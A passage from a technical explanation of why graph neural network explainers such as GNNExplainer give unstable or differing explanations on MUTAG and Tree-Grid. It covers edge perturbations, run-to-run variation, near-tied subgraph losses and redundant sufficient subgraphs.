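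On MUTAG, changing two edges replaced 64.8% of the explanation for both GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and 69.9% for GSAT. Two random changes replaced 34.6%, 44.7% and 26.1% respectively. Some of this change is probably ordinary variation between runs. Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran GNNExplainer repeatedly on unchanged MUTAG graphs and compared the top six edges from each run. On average, 4.78 edges appeared in only one of the two sets compared, so about 2.4 of the six edges, or 40%, changed from run to run.

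But random starting values cannot explain everything. A simple gradient method has no random start, yet the altered graphs changed 53.5% of the edges it chose, compared with 17.7% for random changes.

A changed explanation may still be correct. Suppose a small change to the four-edge graph lowers the coefficient of bc from 2.2 to 1.9. The probability for the whole graph falls only from 0.90 to 0.87, but the loss of {b, c} rises to 0.341, while that of {a} stays at 0.313. With a budget of two edges, the best explanation changes from {b, c} to {a}, or to {a, b} or {a, c} if the explainer must return two edges. The exact optimum can therefore be fragile too when two subgraphs have nearly equal losses.

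### When several subgraphs are sufficient

Disagreement between explanations is not by itself evidence of error. Funke and colleagues found that completely separate parts of a graph can each support the same prediction. If either of two nitro groups is enough for the prediction, two runs may return different groups, each sufficient but neither showing all the evidence.

The consistency figures for Tree-Grid should be read with the same caution, because they don't measure whether the explanations are correct. GNNExplainer's top six edges differed by an average of 4.39 between runs, and matching representations reduced this to 2.21. The grid has 12 edges, so an explainer that picked six of them at random would always stay within the correct motif, yet two of its explanations would differ by 6 on average. An explainer that always returned the same six wrong edges would get a perfect score of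 0.

Running the model on the competing subgraphs helps distinguish redundancy from error. If one has a much higher loss at the same size, the solver probably failed in that run. If both have low losses, the next step is to remove them separately and then together. In the four-edge example, the probability stays at 0.5 or above after removing either {a} or {b, c}, but removing both lowers it to 0.119. The model was using both, so a user needs to see both to know what it relied on.
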